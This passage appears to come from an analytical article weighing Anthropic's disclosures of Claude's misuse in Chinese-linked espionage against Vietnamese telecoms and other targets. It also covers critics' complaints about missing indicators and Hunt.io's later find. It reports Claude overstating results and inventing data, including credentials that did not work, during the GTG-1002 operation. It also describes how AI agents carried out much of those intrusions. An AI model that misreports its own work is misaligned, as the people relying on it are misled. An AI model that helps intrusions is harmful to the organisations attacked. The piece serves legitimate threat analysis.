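"Appears" is a reasonable word, because Anthropic could read the actor's messages and Claude's answers but could not see the Vietnamese networks. In its November 2025 report on GTG-1002, the group behind the largely automated spying campaign, Anthropic acknowledged that it can see only how Claude is used. If it concluded that the Vietnam actor had broken into the networks, it presumably relied on what the actor typed or pasted into the conversation, such as a list of files on a server or a question about which machine to attack next.

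Material like that can be convincing, but it can also mislead. For example, a server that looks like a victim's may be a practice machine or a decoy. Claude's own statements are even weaker evidence. According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data during GTG-1002's operation. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery.

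Anthropic probably also saw less of the Vietnam campaign than of GTG-1002's. An agent receives the output of the commands it runs, so its session contains a record of the intrusion. If Claude was only an assistant in the Vietnam campaign, Anthropic saw only what the actor chose to share. The actor could have asked for an exploit, used it successfully and never mentioned it again. Anthropic may therefore have overestimated or underestimated how many systems the actor got into.

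In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic said that it had "validated a handful of successful intrusions" among roughly 30 targets and had notified affected organisations where appropriate. It reported no such validation for Vietnam, and didn't say how many organisations the actor got into or how far. A "compromised" phone company could have had its public website hacked or an intruder in its subscriber database, which would be much more serious for its customers.

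### Reactions in August and September 2025

The Vietnam case got very little attention. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, led with the extortion case and gave Vietnam one bullet point in a list of eight other misuses. It reported that the actor used Claude "to enhance cyber operations", but not whether the operations had worked. The Star also led with extortion and covered Vietnam in one sentence. Neither BBC's *AI firm says its technology weaponised by hackers* nor heise online's *Threat report* mentions Vietnam. The BBC article covers the extortionist and the North Korean remote workers, and the heise online article also covers romance scams and ransomware.

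It isn't surprising that only two outlets covered the Vietnam case. Anthropic had put other cases first, and the extortion case had ransom demands of up to $500,000 and victims in health care and the emergency services. The Vietnam case had no named victim for reporters to contact. Both outlets repeated Anthropic's account without adding any reporting of their own, so their stories don't confirm it.

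The expert comment was about crime in general. Geoff White, who co-presents a BBC podcast about North Korean hackers, told the BBC that AI "isn't currently creating entirely new crimewaves" and that many ransomware attacks still start with phishing emails or software flaws. heise online praised Anthropic for avoiding vagueness and describing real events. That praise is fair for the extortion case, but much less so for the Vietnam page.

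Anthropic's disclosure came out on 27 August, the same day as bigger news for specialists in Chinese espionage. Thirteen countries issued a joint warning about China-linked hackers in telecom and government networks, according to *Cyber Brief 25-09* (2025), the monthly digest of CERT-EU, the EU institutions' cybersecurity service. The warning named Salt Typhoon and concentrated on routers, particularly those of major telecom providers. It makes the general pattern of targets in Anthropic's account more credible. But the methods were different, since Anthropic's account doesn't mention routers.

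The August report seems to have drawn no public response from Vietnam's government, the country's main phone companies (Viettel, VNPT and MobiFone) or China's foreign ministry, though a brief statement in the local press could easily have gone unnoticed.

The nearest thing to a Vietnamese view came from Viettel Cyber Security, in a 55-page report on threats in the third quarter of 2025. According to VietNamNet, the company's experts judged that attackers in some APT cases had used AI to automate reconnaissance and the exploitation of software flaws, and that this had significantly raised their success rate. The report is relevant because Viettel is the kind of company the actor targeted, and Anthropic published its disclosure during that quarter. But VietNamNet's article mentions neither Claude nor China, and the judgement may well cover several groups.

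We can infer little from the silence of the victims and Vietnam's government. The victims may not have known about the campaign. Even if they did, a phone company has commercial reasons to keep quiet about spies in its network. The government may have preferred to raise the matter with Beijing privately or not at all.

### The missing evidence

Anthropic's page on the case leaves out the victims' names, the dates of the activity and any indicators of compromise, each of which would let outsiders check part of the story. Reporters and regulators could question the victims if they were named. If a phone company had the dates and the addresses of the actor's proxies, it would know which months of its logs to search and what to search for. Fingerprints of the actor's tools would help less, because changing a single character in a file changes its fingerprint.

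Anthropic probably holds some of this. It can see the internet addresses from which people connect to Claude, and an actor who asks for help with a chain of proxies may well paste in the proxies' addresses. Anthropic also had no blanket rule against publishing such details, since it included the address of the ransomware seller's hidden website and the seller's contact email in the same report.

There are legitimate reasons to withhold victims' names and technical indicators. Naming a hacked company without its consent can harm it further, and the attacker can learn from published indicators what investigators know. The authorities may also have given defenders in Vietnam details that were not made public.

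Investigators who work from the victims' side can usually establish more. In July 2025 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on a China-linked group that spent ten months infiltrating telecom companies in South-west Asia. According to CERT-EU's summary, Unit 42 found indicators of compromise at companies in several countries but no clear evidence that the intruders had collected or removed data. Anthropic could hardly have told from conversations with Claude whether intruders who had compromised a network had also taken data from it.

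### The argument over GTG-1002

Few people complained about missing evidence in August, although Sriram noted the lack of technical indicators. Most of the complaints came in November 2025 and were about GTG-1002.

Anthropic reported that this group had connected Claude Code to ordinary hacking tools and used it to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It estimated that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Humans picked the targets and approved major steps, such as moving from scanning to attacking, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to keep. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out largely without human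 intervention.

Many security researchers were unimpressed, mainly because they could not act on the report. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a consultant known as Kostas T, who complained that defenders had received no indicators of compromise and called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". An offensive security specialist called djnn argued that a threat report is meant to help others find the same attacker on their own networks. Such reports normally give domain names, file fingerprints, dates and tool names, but djnn found none of these in this one.

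The Stack contrasted Anthropic's report with one that the security firm Volexity had published on 8 October. Volexity concluded with "a high degree of confidence" that a group it suspected of links to China was using AI. Unlike Anthropic, it published indicators. Volexity studied the attacks and inferred the use of AI from clues such as their pace and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic could see the AI at work but had to infer much of what happened to the victims.

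Other critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated how new the attack was. The researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in DeepLearning.AI's *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, wrote, "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here." Researchers cited in the same article argued that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input, and that they were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools. The small number of successful intrusions also weakened the claim of a dangerous new capability.

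A few critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had a stake in such regulation, since Meta had released open models. The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had made a similar accusation of fear-mongering in October, before the report appeared.

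Anthropic had already addressed some of this criticism in its report. It stated that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and that they wrote code mainly to connect those tools, not to create new capabilities. It considered the attack new because humans did so little of the work. Its evidence was the pace of the activity, which reached several requests per second, too fast for someone typing instructions. That is a good argument, but outsiders can't check it because only Anthropic has the logs. Anthropic also volunteered that Claude had fabricated information, which critics then used against the report.

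Later evidence has gone against the sceptics' view of what agents can do. Agents are now common in the cases Anthropic publishes, and investigators outside the company have recovered logs of an AI agent at work in real intrusions. The criticism about indicators was fair. Anthropic now publishes them for several of its cases, including internet addresses used by the ShinyHunters affiliates, though it hasn't said that the criticism prompted the change.

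In a brief reply, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China does not support hacking, according to a *New York Times* report cited in *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. Anthropic had not explained how it linked GTG-1002 to the Chinese state, so the ministry had little to rebut.

These critics were not discussing the Vietnam case, and only some of their complaints carry over to it.

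| Complaint about the GTG-1002 report | Does it fit the Vietnam case? |
|---|---|
| No indicators of compromise | Yes |
| Very little that outsiders can verify | Yes, and more so, because the account is far shorter |
| No names of hacking tools | Partly: Anthropic named Hydra and hashcat, but gave no details of the custom tools |
| No explanation of the link to China | Less: Anthropic gave three grounds, though general ones |
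| Exaggerated novelty | Mostly not: Anthropic described an assistant and claimed no "first" |
| Few successes among many targets | Unknown: Anthropic gave neither number |
| Scaremongering for political ends | Hardly: Anthropic barely publicised the case |

Anthropic itself seems to have lost interest in the Vietnam case. In November it presented GTG-1002 as an escalation from the extortion case and did not mention Vietnam, although the Vietnam case, a suspected Chinese spying campaign, seems the more obvious comparison.

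### Later evidence of similar operations

The best evidence that Chinese-speaking hackers run operations like this comes from outside Anthropic. In June 2026 Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers, searched for machines that gave the same distinctive response as known servers for TencShell, malware that other researchers had tentatively linked to China. It found 13, all in Hong Kong. One had a folder of 2,431 files open to anyone on the internet. According to Hunt.io's *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek to Target Government* (2026), the folder contained victims' source code, attack scripts, copies of login pages, logs from AI sessions and notes in simplified Chinese.

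According to Hunt.io, the operators broke into a Thai government system and took employees' names, positions and national ID numbers. They also broke into an Afghan government application that held citizens' complaints, and attacked two Taiwanese companies, one of which makes telecom equipment. They scanned more than 5,890 government machines in ten countries. Hunt.io notified the affected organisations and national response teams on 6 July, and a week later published the servers' addresses and the malware's fingerprints. Critics of the GTG-1002 report had asked for this kind of evidence, which other investigators can test.

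However, Claude itself may have contributed little or nothing to this operation, because Claude Code is a program that people can connect to other companies' models. Claude Code ran the commands and kept track of the sessions, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek did the reasoning and wrote the scripts. In the Vietnam case, by contrast, Claude supplied advice and code, and the human apparently ran the tools. If the requests went to DeepSeek, Anthropic may also have had little chance of noticing them.

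Hunt.io found suspected Chinese operators using AI tools in attacks on Asian governments, which makes Anthropic's account of Vietnam more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Hunt.io identified no Vietnamese victim and declined to name a group, and the AI logs date from 8 to 12 June 2026, more than nine months after Anthropic published its account.

Anthropic's September 2026 account of GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group probably based in Changsha, is much more detailed than its page on Vietnam. Anthropic named the security companies where one member had interned (Sangfor) and was seeking a job (QiAnXin). It also reported that teams of AI agents scanned foreign governments' networks, while another set searched security products for unknown flaws and produced more than a dozen possible finds in one month. Thirteen more agents collected public material, including US military documents, on a schedule.

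This shows how much Anthropic can sometimes learn about the people behind an account. It may have known far less about the Vietnam actor, or known a good deal and not disclosed it. Anthropic did not name a state sponsor for GTG-10007 even with all this detail, which makes the brief reference to "Chinese APT operations" in the Vietnam case look a little bold.

GTG-10007 is another reason not to read too much into a target list. The group looked at government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, which suggests state espionage, but Anthropic wrote that the group's hands-on work was "exclusively" against victims inside China. That is hard to reconcile with the citizen records taken from a Southeast Asian government agency, unless the group's automated agents took them.

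GTG-10007 is in one respect weaker evidence about the Vietnam case than Hunt.io's find, because it comes from Anthropic, as the Vietnam disclosure did, and outsiders can't check either one. Anthropic published indicators for other groups in the September report but none for this one, and it did not say which country the Southeast Asian agency belonged to. Vietnam is possible, but Anthropic drew no connection between the two cases, and the cases in that report start only after Anthropic had disclosed the Vietnam campaign.
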